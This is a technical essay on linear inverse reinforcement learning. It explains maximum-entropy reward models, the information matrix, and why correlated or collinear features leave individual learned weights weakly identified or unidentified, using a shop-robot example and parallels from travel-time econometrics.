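# Correlated Features and Misleading Weights in Linear Inverse Reinforcement Learning

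## Linear rewards learned from demonstrations, and how their weights are read

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a numerical score for how well things are going, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and searches for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the problem: given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, determine the reward function it is optimising. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presents algorithms for the problem, including one for rewards that are linear in a set of chosen quantities.

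Usually the agent is a person and the learner is a machine. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-driving car that has to merge into a crowded freeway. The car could use recorded trajectories of cars on entry ramps to learn how a typical driver trades safety against speed.

Writing a reward by hand is harder than demonstrating the behavior, because the designer must decide exactly how much each consideration counts. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither was confident that he could specify these weights. Engineers in that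 position tend to adjust the reward until the machine behaves as they want.

A learner cannot simply copy the demonstrated steering, because the traffic is different every time. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) unusable, whereas the reward behind it should still hold. This hope of transfer is a large part of the case for learning rewards, and it depends on the learned reward being correct beyond the situations in the recordings.

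### The linear reward

Much of the early work gave the reward a very simple form. A feature is a named number that one can compute from a state or a trajectory, such as speed or the distance to the nearest person. Add up each feature over the states of a trajectory τ, collect the totals in a list f(τ), and multiply each total by a weight:

R(τ) = w·f(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + wₖfₖ(τ)

A positive weight means that more of the feature increases the reward, and a negative weight means that more of it decreases the reward. The designer chooses the features, and the algorithm learns only the weights. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes a taxi route by 22 feature totals, which are the miles driven on each kind of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of each kind of turn. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic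 Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) uses speed, acceleration along and across the lane, jerk, closeness to the cars ahead and behind, collisions, and the braking that a manoeuvre forces on other drivers.

The example from here on is a smaller one, in which a robot carries stock through a shop and a person steers it for a while to show how it should move. Each run begins at a point from which several aisles lead to the destination. The starting situation is a scene, the possible runs from it are the alternatives, and the run the person steers is the demonstration. Each run has two features, speed and clearance (the distance to the nearest person or obstacle). Both are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 over the alternatives, so a speed of 1 means one standard deviation faster than average. The demonstrator's true weights, which the learning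 algorithm is not given, are 0.3 on speed and 0.5 on clearance. Runs through wider aisles are faster and have more clearance, so the two features have a correlation of 0.95 among the alternatives.

One scene with three aisles might look like this. The last column comes from the model in the next part.

| Aisle | Speed | Clearance | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
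| Medium | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.02 | 0.26 |
| Narrow | −1.1 | −1.2 | −0.93 | 0.11 |

### The maximum-entropy model

If a learned reward only had to make the demonstrated run the best available, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any demonstration, since every run would tie for best. Arora and Doshi trace this difficulty back to Ng and Russell. People also choose inconsistently, and a demonstrator who takes the narrow aisle one time in ten is not optimal under any sensible weights.

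Abbeel and Ng had found a way round part of this problem. If the true reward is linear in the features, a learner whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's earns the same reward, whatever the true weights are. But many patterns of behaviour can produce the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues therefore chose the probability distribution over trajectories that has the greatest entropy among those matching the demonstrated averages, which adds no assumptions beyond the match.

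Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this out as an optimisation: maximise −Σ P log P, on condition that the probabilities sum to one and that the expected total of every feature equals the demonstrated one. The exponential form follows in one step. Attach a multiplier to each condition, set the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero, and log P(τ) comes out as w·f(τ) plus a constant, where w holds the multipliers on the feature conditions. For a scene with alternatives 1, 2, …, n,

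P(i) = exp(w·fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w·fⱼ)

Each weight is therefore set to whatever value makes its feature's average match the demonstrations, given all the other weights. Runs with equal reward are equally probable, and an extra point of reward multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In the table, the wide aisle beats the narrow one by 1.79 points, so the odds in its favor are about six to one. Doubling both weights would not change the ranking of the aisles, but it would raise the wide aisle's probability from 0.63 to 0.83, so the overall size of the weights also depends on how consistently the person chooses.

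Fitting the model means choosing w to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. Each scene contributes to the log-likelihood

L(w) = w·f_demo − log Σᵢ exp(w·fᵢ)

The derivative of the second term is the average of the alternatives' features, weighted by their probabilities. The gradient is therefore

∇L(w) = f_demo − Σᵢ P(i) fᵢ

or demonstrated features minus expected features. At the true weights, the expected features in the three-aisle scene are 0.67 for speed and 0.48 for clearance. A demonstration through the wide aisle pushes the two weights up by amounts proportional to 0.53 and 0.52; one through the narrow aisle pushes them down, by 1.77 and 1.68. If the person really does choose with the probabilities in the table, these pushes cancel over many runs and the weights stay where they are.

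The likelihood is concave when the alternatives are fixed, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. At the maximum, the model's expected features equal the demonstrated ones. Ziebart and colleagues conclude from this, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the learner performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the demonstrator's actual weights are. This guarantee is about performance, and it would hold even if the learned weights were quite different from the true ones.

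The choice of alternatives in the sum matters because the model learns by contrasting the chosen run with the runs the person passed up. Ziebart and colleagues could not list every route in a road network of over 300,000 segments around Pittsburgh, so they restricted the sum to a class of reasonably good ones. Huang and colleagues generated about 30 candidate trajectories per five-second scene, varying the target lane and the final speed. When they let the surrounding cars follow their recorded paths instead of reacting to each candidate, the average error fell slightly on the training scenes (from 1.57 metres to 1.53) but rose on new scenes (from 2.07 to 2.15). They suspect that the unreactive cars made some realistic candidates look like crashes, which biased the sum.

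### A prior, or a comparison, in place of a single best fit

Ramachandran and Amir objected to looking for one reward when the data rarely single one out. Their Bayesian version starts from a prior distribution over rewards and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations. For linear rewards this reads

p(w | demonstrations) ∝ p(w) · exp(L(w))

with L now summed over all scenes. The result is a spread of plausible weights instead of a point. A bell-shaped prior centred on zero amounts to a penalty on large weights, and Huang and colleagues subtract just such a penalty, the squared weights times 0.01, to prevent overfitting. In their own paper Ramachandran and Amir put the prior on the reward of each state, not on the weights of named features, and they model single actions: an action's probability grows exponentially with its long-run reward, multiplied by a parameter for confidence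 in the demonstrator. Ziebart and colleagues criticised this action-by-action approach. With three equally good routes, two of which share a first turn, it gives one route half the probability and the others a quarter each.

Sometimes a person cannot easily steer the robot but can say which of two recorded runs is better. Such an answer fits the same formula, with only two alternatives in the scene:

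P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(f_A − f_B)))

This is logistic regression on the difference between the two runs' features, and it gives the wide aisle a probability of 0.86 against the narrow one. Only the difference matters. The same is true of demonstrations, where adding a constant to the speed of every alternative in a scene leaves the probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore inform a weight only through differences between runs that the person could have chosen.

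### Reading a weight

A neural network can represent far more complicated rewards than a weighted sum. Huang and colleagues still used a weighted sum because its terms have "explicit physical meanings" and because they wanted to express and interpret the preferences of individual drivers. Another advantage, described in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), is that a reward built on chosen features carries over to any new scenario with the same features. An engineer can also inspect the weights and change any that seem wrong.

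The taxi study shows the appeal of reading the weights. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to trips by 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers and converted the learned costs into seconds, with interstate driving set at 65 miles per hour. This gave an equivalent in seconds for each kind of turn and each mile of each kind of road, plus a fixed 1.4 seconds for every road segment. Ratios of weights work as exchange rates in the same way. The shop demonstrator's weights of 0.5 on clearance and 0.3 on speed imply that one standard deviation of clearance is worth about 1.7 standard deviations of speed.

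Huang and colleagues interpret each driver's weights separately. One driver on US Highway 101 had a larger weight on speed than on comfort, and the model assigned a probability of nearly 75% to the lane change this driver made to overtake. Another driver's weights favoured comfort, and the model assigned 88% to staying in lane. They fixed the collision weight at −10 for every driver because this improved the model's predictions, so that weight does not represent a preference.

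Both studies support such readings with evidence about prediction. The taxi model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72% for a model that picks the fastest road. In new scenes, the personalised driving models missed the driver's end point by 2.07 metres on average, compared with 4.99 metres for a constant-speed model. These are real successes, but they test the reward as a whole rather than its individual weights, and nobody has the drivers' true weights to check against. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing rewards directly, since different rewards can lead to the same best policy, and recommend measuring how much value the learned behaviour loses. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, call the weight vector a person's "preferences" and do compare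 learned weights with true ones. They can do so because their demonstrators are simulated grid walkers whose weights they set themselves.

Abbeel and Ng were more careful about interpreting learned weights than many of their successors. They taught a simulated car five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each, and reported that the weights "generally make intuitive sense" although their theory guaranteed nothing about them. For the careful style, the weights were negative on collisions and on leaving the road, and largest for the right lane, as expected. The fifth style was to keep to the middle lane and ignore every other car, and its weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.0094 compared with 0.81 for the middle lane. This more plausibly reflects the method than a preference for collisions. The method chooses weights under which the demonstrator outscores other policies,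 so it can reward anything the demonstrator did more often than those policies did, intended or not.

A weight in the formula for R measures only how much the reward changes when its feature rises by one unit and every other feature stays the same. For the shop robot, a speed weight of 0.3 means that, between two aisles with the same clearance, the demonstrator prefers the one that is a standard deviation faster at odds of 1.35 to 1. Between two equally fast aisles, the demonstrator prefers the one with a standard deviation more clearance at odds of 1.65 to 1.

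A weight gives the value of changing one feature while the others stay fixed, a condition that is easy to forget and can change what the weight means. Huang and colleagues measure the risk from the car ahead by the time gap, which is the distance to that car divided by the driver's speed. A driver 20 metres behind another car at 20 metres per second has a gap of one second. Speeding up to 25 metres per second at the same distance shortens the gap to 0.8 seconds and raises the risk feature. To keep that feature fixed at the higher speed, the driver would have to drop back to 25 metres. The speed weight in that model is therefore the value of going faster with a proportionally longer distance to the car in front, which is not what most people would understand by "this driver likes speed".

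In the shop, the condition requires an aisle that is faster than another but no roomier. With a correlation of 0.95, the robot will seldom see one, so little evidence supports the separate readings of 0.3 and 0.5.

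## Why correlated features leave separate weights undetermined

The gradient of the log-likelihood gives the direction in which a demonstration changes the weights. How tightly a set of demonstrations constrains the weights depends on the second derivative, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move away from their best values. With correlated features, the log-likelihood curves sharply for some changes to the weights, so small errors make the demonstrations clearly less probable, but it is nearly flat for others, so even large errors barely affect the fit.

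### The information matrix

For one scene the gradient is f_demo − f̄, where f̄ = Σᵢ P(i) fᵢ is the average of the alternatives' features under the model's probabilities. The demonstrated features do not change with the weights, but the probabilities do. Differentiating the exponential formula gives

∂P(i)/∂w = P(i)(fᵢ − f̄)

so raising a weight moves probability towards the alternatives with more than the average amount of that feature. The derivative of the gradient is then −Σᵢ P(i) fᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)ᵀ. Because the terms P(i)(fᵢ − f̄) add up to zero, subtracting f̄ from the first fᵢ changes nothing, and

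∇²L(w) = −Σᵢ P(i)(fᵢ − f̄)(fᵢ − f̄)ᵀ

Apart from the minus sign, this is the covariance matrix of the features among the alternatives, with each alternative counted in proportion to its probability. The information matrix I(w) is the sum of these covariance matrices over all scenes. Its diagonal entries are the summed variances of each feature, and its other entries are the summed covariances of each pair.

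Changing the weights by v changes each run's reward by v·f. The curvature of the log-likelihood in that direction, vᵀI(w)v, is the variance of this change among the alternatives. If every run's reward changes by about the same amount, the probabilities hardly move, and v is a flat direction. In the three-aisle scene, raising both weights by 1 changes the rewards of the wide, medium and narrow aisles by 2.2, 0.0 and −2.3, with a variance of 2.3. Raising the speed weight by 1 and lowering the clearance weight by 1 changes them by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, with a variance of 0.0009.

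The second derivative of the log-likelihood does not depend on the demonstrated features. McFadden (1976) notes this property in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of statistical models of choice among separate options, for the multinomial logit model, the economists' name for the same exponential formula. An engineer with a rough guess at the weights could therefore work out, before anyone steers the robot, how much a given set of scenes will reveal about them. According to *Learning Maximum Entropy Models from finite size datasets* (2015), the covariance of the observed quantities, the curvature of the log-likelihood and the Fisher information (the covariance of the log-likelihood's gradient) differ in a general fitting problem but are equal in maximum-entropy models.

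So far we have assumed that the person picks a whole run at once and nothing happens by chance. Someone who steers step by step among wandering customers controls only part of what happens to the clearance. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) derives the matrix for this case. It uses "feature advantages" instead of features. These measure how much more of a feature the person can expect after taking an action than after an average action in the same state. Random starting points and events drop out. If a customer steps in front of the robot and the clearance falls, that fall adds no information about the clearance weight, because the person steering did not choose it.

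*Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the common simplification of treating the likelihood of a person's successive actions as concave. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that random events add a term to that likelihood, which can make it non-concave. In their two-step example, the negative log-likelihood is 1.29 and 1.48 at two reward settings but 1.64 halfway between them. The objective that matches feature averages stays convex, and the covariance formula describes its curvature. The two objectives agree when chance plays no part, as in the shop's aisles.

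Pairwise comparisons have an information matrix of the same kind. If p is the model's probability that the person prefers A to B, and Δf = f_A − f_B, then differentiating the logistic formula twice and adding up over the comparisons gives

I(w) = Σ p(1−p) Δf Δfᵀ

which is the covariance formula with two alternatives in each scene. McFadden's survey leads to the same factor by another route. When a person answers the same comparison R times, the logarithm of the observed odds has a variance of about 1/(R p(1−p)), so a least-squares fit should give that comparison a weight of R p(1−p).

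The factor is largest, at ¼, when the person is equally likely to choose either option, and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain. Each comparison also gives information only about how the weights combine along its own Δf. For the wide aisle against the medium one, Δf is 1.1 for both features. The person prefers the wide aisle with probability 0.71, and that probability doesn't change if one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount. Asking this question a thousand times would give a precise estimate of the sum of the weights but no information about how that sum divides between them.

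### Exact collinearity

That comparison is a special case of a general result. We can build a matrix X by subtracting, in each scene, one trajectory's features from those of each other trajectory and using the differences as rows. If there is a non-zero v with Xv = 0, then w and w + v give every trajectory the same probability in every scene, so no demonstrations can distinguish them. Otherwise, any two different weight vectors give different probabilities in at least one scene.

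The proof needs only the odds between two alternatives in a scene:

P(i)/P(j) = exp(w·(fᵢ − fⱼ))

Replacing w by w + v multiplies these odds by exp(v·(fᵢ − fⱼ)). Every fᵢ − fⱼ is, up to sign, a row of X or the difference of two rows, so v·(fᵢ − fⱼ) = 0 and the factor is 1. The probabilities sum to one, so the odds determine them, and they are also unchanged. Conversely, if w and w′ give the same probabilities everywhere, then all the log-odds agree, so (w′ − w)·(fᵢ − fⱼ) = 0 for every pair, and hence X(w′ − w) = 0.

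More demonstrations in the same scenes would not determine the separate weights, because each one adds a term to the log-likelihood that has the same value at w as at w plus any multiple of v. The best-fitting weights therefore form a line. McFadden describes the logit log-likelihood as strictly concave, which is true only when there is no such line.

Suppose the shop's narrow aisle had a clearance of −1.3 instead of −1.2. Speed would then exceed clearance by exactly 0.2 in all three aisles, and v = (1, −1) would satisfy Xv = 0. The demonstrator's true weights, 0.3 on speed and 0.5 on clearance, would predict the same choices as 0.8 and 0, or as −5 and 5.8. The sum of the weights would still be fixed at 0.8. In general, the data determine a combination c·w if and only if c·v = 0 for every v that satisfies Xv = 0, so one collinear pair of features does not make the weight of a third feature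 undetermined if that feature has no part in the relation.

*Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, part of the documentation for EconIRL, a software package that estimates rewards from behaviour, proves the same theorem for single actions. It treats the theorem as the last step from a recovered reward to recovered weights, which can fail even when every earlier step has succeeded. In one special case, a feature takes the same value whatever the agent does, so its column of X is zero and its weight could be any number. In the shop, "progress towards the destination" would be such a feature, because every run that arrives has made the same total progress.

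Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect this case to potential shaping, which assigns a value to each state and gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the drop in that value. The total shaping reward therefore depends only on where the run began. They prove that a weight change leaves behaviour unchanged exactly when it alters the reward only by a shaping term, ignoring situations that never arise. They also prove that these changes are the same at every weight vector, so an engineer can look for exactly flat directions without knowing the true weights.

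Features that are linearly independent in the usual sense can still leave the weights undetermined, because adding a constant to every reward has no effect on choice. In the altered shop no multiple of speed equals clearance, yet the rewards 0.3 × speed + 0.5 × clearance and 0.8 × speed differ by 0.1 in every aisle. The demonstrations can therefore determine the reward of these aisles, up to a constant, without determining the two weights. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) allow for this in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in a theorem about learning one linear reward from two experts who act in different environments. The theorem requires linearly independent features and a further rank condition, and it guarantees the reward only up to a constant when some weighted sum of the features is constant, as it is in the altered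 aisles.

Because X contains only differences within scenes, a correlation computed over the pooled data can be misleading. If the shop had a second part in which speed exceeded clearance by 1.5 in every aisle, the two features would be less correlated over all the aisles together, but Xv would still be zero and the weights would be no better determined. Pairwise correlations can also miss a relation among many features. If nine features are uncorrelated with equal variance and a tenth equals one third of their sum, the tenth has a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the others, even though the ten are exactly collinear.

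### Fifty demonstrations with a correlation of 0.95

Measured features seldom obey an exact relation, so X nearly always has full rank, even when the demonstrations can barely distinguish one set of weights from another. Rolland and colleagues warn, in connection with estimated transition probabilities, that the rank of a matrix is very sensitive to small perturbations. For example, moving the narrow aisle's clearance back from −1.3 to −1.2 gives X rank two, so the weights are identified under the theorem. But a speed weight of 1.3 and a clearance weight of −0.5, which has the wrong sign, predict the three aisles with probabilities 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10, while the true weights give 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. It would take about 6,500 runs through this scene for the demonstrations to favour the true weights by 20 to 1 on average.

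Other scenes separate the features a little better, so the correlation over the whole running example is 0.95 rather than closer to 1. If 50 demonstrations in varied scenes each contribute, on average, a variance of 1 for each feature and a covariance of 0.95, the information matrix has 50 on its diagonal and 47.5 off it. The variance of 1 is a slightly generous round figure, since the three-aisle scene contributes only about 0.6 for each feature.

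To get from this matrix to errors in the weights, one needs an approximation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall the classical result that, as the number of demonstrations n grows, the error in the estimated weights approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n. H is the average curvature per demonstration and G is the covariance of the gradient from one demonstration. When the person really does choose as the model assumes, G equals H and the covariance of the error is simply the inverse of the information matrix. For two features with correlation ρ this gives

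standard error of each weight = 1/√(n(1 − ρ²))

With n = 50 and ρ = 0.95, 1 − ρ² is 0.0975 and the standard error is 0.45, compared with 1/√50, or 0.14, without correlation. The ratio of the two variances, 1/(1 − ρ²), is the variance inflation factor from ordinary regression. Here it is 10.3, so 50 demonstrations determine each weight about as well as five demonstrations with uncorrelated features would.

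The errors in the two weights are not independent. They have a correlation of −0.95, because a speed weight that is too high can be made good by a clearance weight that is too low. The sum and the difference of the weights therefore fare very differently:

standard error of the sum = √(2/(n(1 + ρ))) = 0.14

standard error of the difference = √(2/(n(1 − ρ))) = 0.89

The true sum is 0.8, so the demonstrations show fairly precisely how much this person favours aisles that are both faster and roomier. The true difference, speed minus clearance, is −0.2, which is much smaller in magnitude than the error of 0.89.

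The estimated weights can also have the wrong sign. The speed weight has a mean of 0.3 and a standard error of 0.45, so zero is 0.66 standard errors below the mean, and a normally distributed estimate would be negative about 25% of the time. The clearance weight has a mean of 0.5, which is 1.10 standard errors above zero, so its estimate would be negative about 13% of the time. Both estimates are almost never negative together, because the mean of their sum is more than five standard errors above zero. Exactly one weight therefore has the wrong sign in about 39% of samples, and in those samples the ratio of the weights, which is the exchange rate between clearance and speed, also has the wrong sign.

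The same formulas give the figures for other correlations, again with 50 demonstrations.

| Correlation | Standard error of each weight | Standard error of the sum | Standard error of the difference | Speed weight negative | Clearance weight negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 10% | 2% |
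| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 38% | 31% |

A correlation of 0.5 barely affects how well the separate weights can be estimated, and most of the loss in precision comes above 0.8. The sum of the weights gets slightly easier to estimate as the correlation rises, because fast runs are then more likely to be roomy too, which makes the total of the two features vary more between runs.

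The log-likelihood, plotted over the two weights, is a long, narrow ridge. It runs from a high speed weight and a low clearance weight to the reverse, and its contours are ellipses about six times as long as they are wide. Suppose the best fit happens to fall on the true weights. Based on the curvature at the peak, a speed weight of 0 and a clearance weight of 0.8 make the 50 demonstrations 80% as probable as the best fit does, even though this pair ignores speed. A speed weight of 0.8 and a clearance weight of 0, which ignore clearance, make them 54% as probable. Raising both weights by 0.5 moves the same distance from the best fit as this second pair, but makes the demonstrations tens of billions of times less probable.

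In Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian version, the posterior is stretched along the ridge, and the prior has the most influence where the data have the least. With a bell-shaped prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight, the prior supplies about 1% of the posterior's precision (the inverse of its variance) along the sum of the weights and 29% along their difference. If the features are exactly collinear, the likelihood is constant along the line of best fits, so no number of demonstrations can change the relative probability that the prior gives any two points on it.

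Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's main theorem shows why the fit can still be good. They bound the error through (ŵ − w)ᵀH(ŵ − w), where ŵ is the estimate, and prove that this quantity falls in proportion to 1/n. In the shop its average is about 2/50, or 0.04, with half due to the sum and half to the difference. It equals 0.02 when both weights are 0.07 too high, or when one is 0.45 too high and the other 0.45 too low. They also prove that the quantity matches, up to a constant factor, the gap between the demonstrator's distribution over trajectories and the learner's. A learner can therefore imitate this person closely in scenes like the recorded ones even if its split of the total weight between the two features is badly wrong. Their lower bound shows that, when the model is right and chance plays no part, no estimator can improve on the 1/n rate, even if the true weights are known to within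 a small neighbourhood.

All the figures for the shop rely on a large-sample approximation, and 50 demonstrations is not a large sample. McFadden wrote in 1976 that small-sample theory for these models was much less satisfactory than large-sample theory. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, the number of demonstrations needed before the sharper bound applies is inversely proportional to the smallest curvature. That curvature is 0.05 per demonstration for the shop, compared with 1 for uncorrelated features, so the shop needs 20 times as many demonstrations. Because the approximation is least reliable in the low-curvature directions, where the weights are hardest to determine, the 25% and 13% are only rough estimates.

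The figures also hold only if the person chooses according to the maximum-entropy model. If not, G and H differ, and the error along the flat direction depends on the person's actual behavior along it. If their choices had twice the variance the model predicts along that direction, the variance of the estimated difference would also double.

### Not identified and weakly identified

Econometricians say that data identify a quantity if no two of its values could produce the same distribution of observations. The separate weights are not identified in the altered shop, where speed always exceeds clearance by 0.2, but they are weakly identified in the shop where the correlation is 0.95.

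With a correlation of 0.95, more demonstrations of the same kind would make the estimated weights more precise. With 200 demonstrations, the standard error of each weight would fall to 0.23 and the chance of a negative speed weight to 9%. With 500, the standard error would be 0.14, the same as with 50 demonstrations and uncorrelated features, and the speed weight would be negative in about 2% of samples. In the altered shop, even 50,000 demonstrations would not help. Only a scene in which speed and clearance differ in some other way, or an assumption from outside the data, could determine how the weight divides between them.

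Weak identification is thus a matter of degree, with no particular correlation at which a weight stops being usable. It also depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of the weight. With a standard error of 0.45, the estimate of a speed weight of 3 would almost certainly be positive, but the estimate of a weight of 0.3 could easily be negative.

A fitting program gives little warning in either case. It stops when the gradient is close to zero, which happens everywhere along the line of best fits under exact collinearity and nearly everywhere along the top of the ridge otherwise. It then reports one pair of weights to several decimal places, and that pair may depend on the program's starting point and settings as much as on the person who steered.

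### Time and money in travel choices

Economists were estimating weights of this kind from people's journeys long before anyone applied inverse reinforcement learning to taxi routes. McFadden traces one line of work on the logit model to Warner's 1962 analysis of choices between two ways of travelling, and his own work to a problem about the selection of highway routes. In 1965 he wrote a program to fit the model by maximum likelihood, and *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972) followed as a working paper. In his survey, he writes that "all the usual econometric issues appear" in such models, and that most large-sample theory for linear regression carries over to them.

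In these studies the two features are usually the time and cost of a trip, and the aim is to estimate the ratio of their weights, which is the value of travel time. Kraft and Kraft, in *Estimation of the Value of Travel Time*, used 1961 data on rail, air and bus travel between 32 pairs of cities in the north-eastern United States. They observe that for any one mode, time and cost are both linear functions of distance, so when one changes, the other must change too. One of their methods uses this relation directly and averages the ratio of cost to time over the routes. The result depends only on fares and timetables, so it would be the same however much travellers valued their time.

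Their other method, a logit model comparing rail with bus, does use the choices people made. It gave a value of $1.33 an hour, about 41% of the average wage, which agreed with the figure of about 40% in earlier studies. Kraft and Kraft point out that the coefficients have the correct signs. But no coefficient was more than 2.6 standard errors from zero, and correct signs are only modest evidence about the sizes of two weights. In the shop example, both signs are correct in about 61% of samples, including many in which the split between the weights is badly wrong.

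De Grange, Fariña and Ortúzar (2015), in *Dealing with collinearity in travel time valuation*, write that travel time and travel cost are very often highly correlated, which inflates the variance of the estimated value of time. They fitted logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. On simulated data, the penalty reduced both the variance and the mean squared error of the estimate.

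## How narrow demonstrations tie features together

Travel time and cost both grow with distance, but that alone does not make their weights hard to estimate. A traveller going 400 miles faces a long and expensive journey by every mode, so the choice between rail and bus depends only on how the two differ in time and cost over that route. The same distinction between the total values of features and their differences across options applies to robots and drivers, and it is easy to miss in a table of correlations.

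### Variation within a scene and between scenes

The information matrix is a sum of covariance matrices, one for each scene. Let C_s be the covariance of the features among the alternatives in scene s, and f̄_s their average. An engineer who puts the trajectories from all scenes into one table, with equal weight on each scene, will find that

covariance in the table = average of the C_s + covariance of the averages f̄_s

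Only the C_s affect how well the demonstrations determine the weights. The other term measures differences between scenes, which the person did not choose. Two made-up pairs of scenes show how much the two correlations can differ.

| | One scene | The other scene | Pooled correlation | Correlation within each scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads: speed (m/s) and gap (m) | Motorway: 28 or 32, with a gap of 50 or 70 | Town: 8 or 12, with a gap of 10 or 30 | 0.88 | 0 |
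| Shop: speed and clearance | Front: (1.5, −0.5) or (0.5, −1.5) | Back: (−0.5, 1.5) or (−1.5, 0.5) | −0.60 | 1 |

On each road, a driver can combine either speed with either gap. Speeds and gaps are both larger on the motorway, which produces the pooled correlation of 0.88. Within each scene the correlation is zero whatever the driver's weights are, because the exponential formula splits into one factor for speed and another for the gap. The pooled correlation therefore does not make the two weights any harder to estimate separately.

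In the shop, the robot moves fast with little space around it at the front and slowly with plenty of space at the back. The two features are exactly collinear within each scene, even though their pooled correlation of −0.60 looks harmless.

All this assumes that the algorithm compares each demonstration with alternatives from its own scene. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) do this in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, where they sum over trajectories with the same start and goal as each recorded drive. If all demonstrations shared one pool of alternatives, the fit would treat a driver in town as having chosen not to drive at 32 metres per second, and the difference between the roads would be mistaken for evidence about preferences.

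### Where the correlation comes from

Some features vary together because of how they are defined. In Huang and colleagues' driving model, for example, time headway is the gap divided by speed. If every alternative in a scene keeps a gap of 30 metres and the speeds are 18, 20 and 22 metres per second, the headways are 1.67, 1.50 and 1.36 seconds, and their correlation with speed is −0.998. Alternatives with different gaps would weaken this correlation. But log headway equals log gap minus log speed on every trajectory, so a reward that contains all three logarithms has a flat direction that no demonstration can remove.

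Features that count miles can have the same problem. If every mile in the taxi model of Ziebart and colleagues is counted by road type, by speed and by number of lanes, the counts in each of these three groups add up to the length of the route. Adding some amount to the weights of all road types and subtracting the same amount from the weights of all speed classes then leaves every route's reward unchanged.

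Physics can also tie features together. A car rounding a bend of radius r at speed v has a sideways acceleration of v²/r, so on a fixed path the driver cannot change speed without changing sideways acceleration. Wu and colleagues learned weights from 80 drives across a roundabout. Relative to a weight of 1 on lengthwise acceleration, the weight on squared deviation from the speed limit was 0.14 and the weight on sideways acceleration was 0.001. These drivers may not have minded sideways acceleration. But below the speed limit, slowing down raises the speed penalty and lowers the penalty on sideways acceleration, so small weights on both might explain the drivers' speeds about as well as large weights on both. Wu and colleagues do not report the correlations among the features of their alternatives, which would help to decide between these explanations.

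The controls can also tie features together. Suppose the shop robot's software caps its speed in proportion to its clearance, and the person steering always holds the joystick fully forward. Speed is then a fixed multiple of clearance in every recording, because of a safety rule that has nothing to do with the person's preferences.

In the running example, the correlation of 0.95 comes from the layout of the aisles. The robot could physically go slowly down a wide aisle, so an engineer can break this correlation by choosing other scenes, but the relation among the logarithms would hold in any scene.

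Demonstrations also identify a weight only weakly if its feature hardly varies, even when that feature is uncorrelated with the others. For example, if the aisles in each scene allow nearly the same speed, so that the within-scene variance of speed is 0.01 instead of 1, the standard error of the speed weight after 50 demonstrations is 1.4 instead of 0.14. If a feature, such as a kind of floor that none of the training aisles has, never varies, the demonstrations don't identify its weight at all.

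Short recordings make features collinear even when they are not collinear in general. In the first second of a run, a person can mainly vary how hard they push the joystick. The robot's speed and the distance it covers change in proportion to the push, and if a shelf stands straight ahead, the clearance falls in proportion too. For small changes, any smooth feature is a constant plus a multiple of the push, so even if an engineer defined ten features, the recording would contain only one independent direction. More generally, if a person can vary a short run in d independent ways, small variations provide at most d independent combinations of features. Longer runs help because the relations among features change as the robot turns, meets people and reaches other parts of the shop.

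### The algorithm's own set of alternatives

The relevant covariance is the one across the model's alternatives, which may differ from those the person really had. Wu and colleagues generate their alternatives once, before training. Their sampler searches for collision-free paths, smooths them with a simulated steering controller, and finds the fastest speed profile that the car's physical limits allow on each path. It then adds speed curves around that profile, on the assumption that people tend to drive as fast as they can. In an interaction, it does this separately for yielding and for going first.

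Both restrictions affect what the weights can mean. A collision feature would be zero in every sample, so these alternatives could not determine its weight. And if faster paths also have more room, a sampler that stays close to the fastest speed makes speed and room correlated among the alternatives.

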